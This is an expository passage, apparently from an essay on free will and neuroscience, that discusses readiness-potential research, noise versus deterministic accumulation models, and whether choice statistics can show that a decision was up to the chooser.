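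Bogler, Grujičić and Haynes (2023) argue in *Clarifying the nature of stochastic fluctuations and accumulation processes in spontaneous movements* that the evidence for random fluctuations is only indirect and that the constant push contributes more to the model than the noise does. A fully deterministic model, in which activity rises at a different speed each time, can explain the data about as well. In *The readiness potential reflects detailed prediction of action outcome*, Gärtner, Dercksen and colleagues (2025) link the signal to what people expect their action to bring about, which would be surprising if the signal were only noise.

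Free choices may not have a distinctive brain signal. In Fong, Garrett and colleagues (2026), *Tracing the neural trajectories of evidence accumulation and motor preparation processes*, 49 adults picked colours for party balloons, sometimes from two options and sometimes with only one available. None of three brain signals differed reliably between these free and forced choices. In both cases, two of the signals built up to a fixed level before the person responded, and generally rose faster when the person decided faster. The third, the readiness potential measured over the left side of the head, looked more like a late stage in preparing the hand to move.

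### Noise in a model and chance in the world

Even if the noise account is right, it doesn't follow that arbitrary choices are undetermined, because "noise" in these models means variation that the rest of the model doesn't explain. Some of it may have ordinary causes that nobody has measured. Jeay-Bizot, Chishti and colleagues (2026), in *No evidence for modulation of the readiness potential by respiratory phase*, found that people who press a button whenever they like do so slightly more often while breathing out. A researcher who recorded only the presses would treat the resulting variation as noise, but could predict some of it by recording breathing too. However many such causes researchers find, any remaining variation could be undetermined or could have causes they have missed.

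The simulations can't settle this either, because a computer can reproduce the shape of the readiness potential using pseudorandom numbers, which involve no real chance.

Choice statistics also don't show whether a choice was up to the person who made it. Suppose two lists of a hundred Ps and Qs have the same entropy and the same number of switches. One was typed by someone who had practised with Neuringer's feedback, and the other by a participant in Ebert and Wegner's random group, who was copying letters from a screen. Only the first person decided how to vary the letters, but we couldn't tell that from the lists. To find out, we would have to change the letters on the screen, or give both people a reason to type only Ps, and see what each did.
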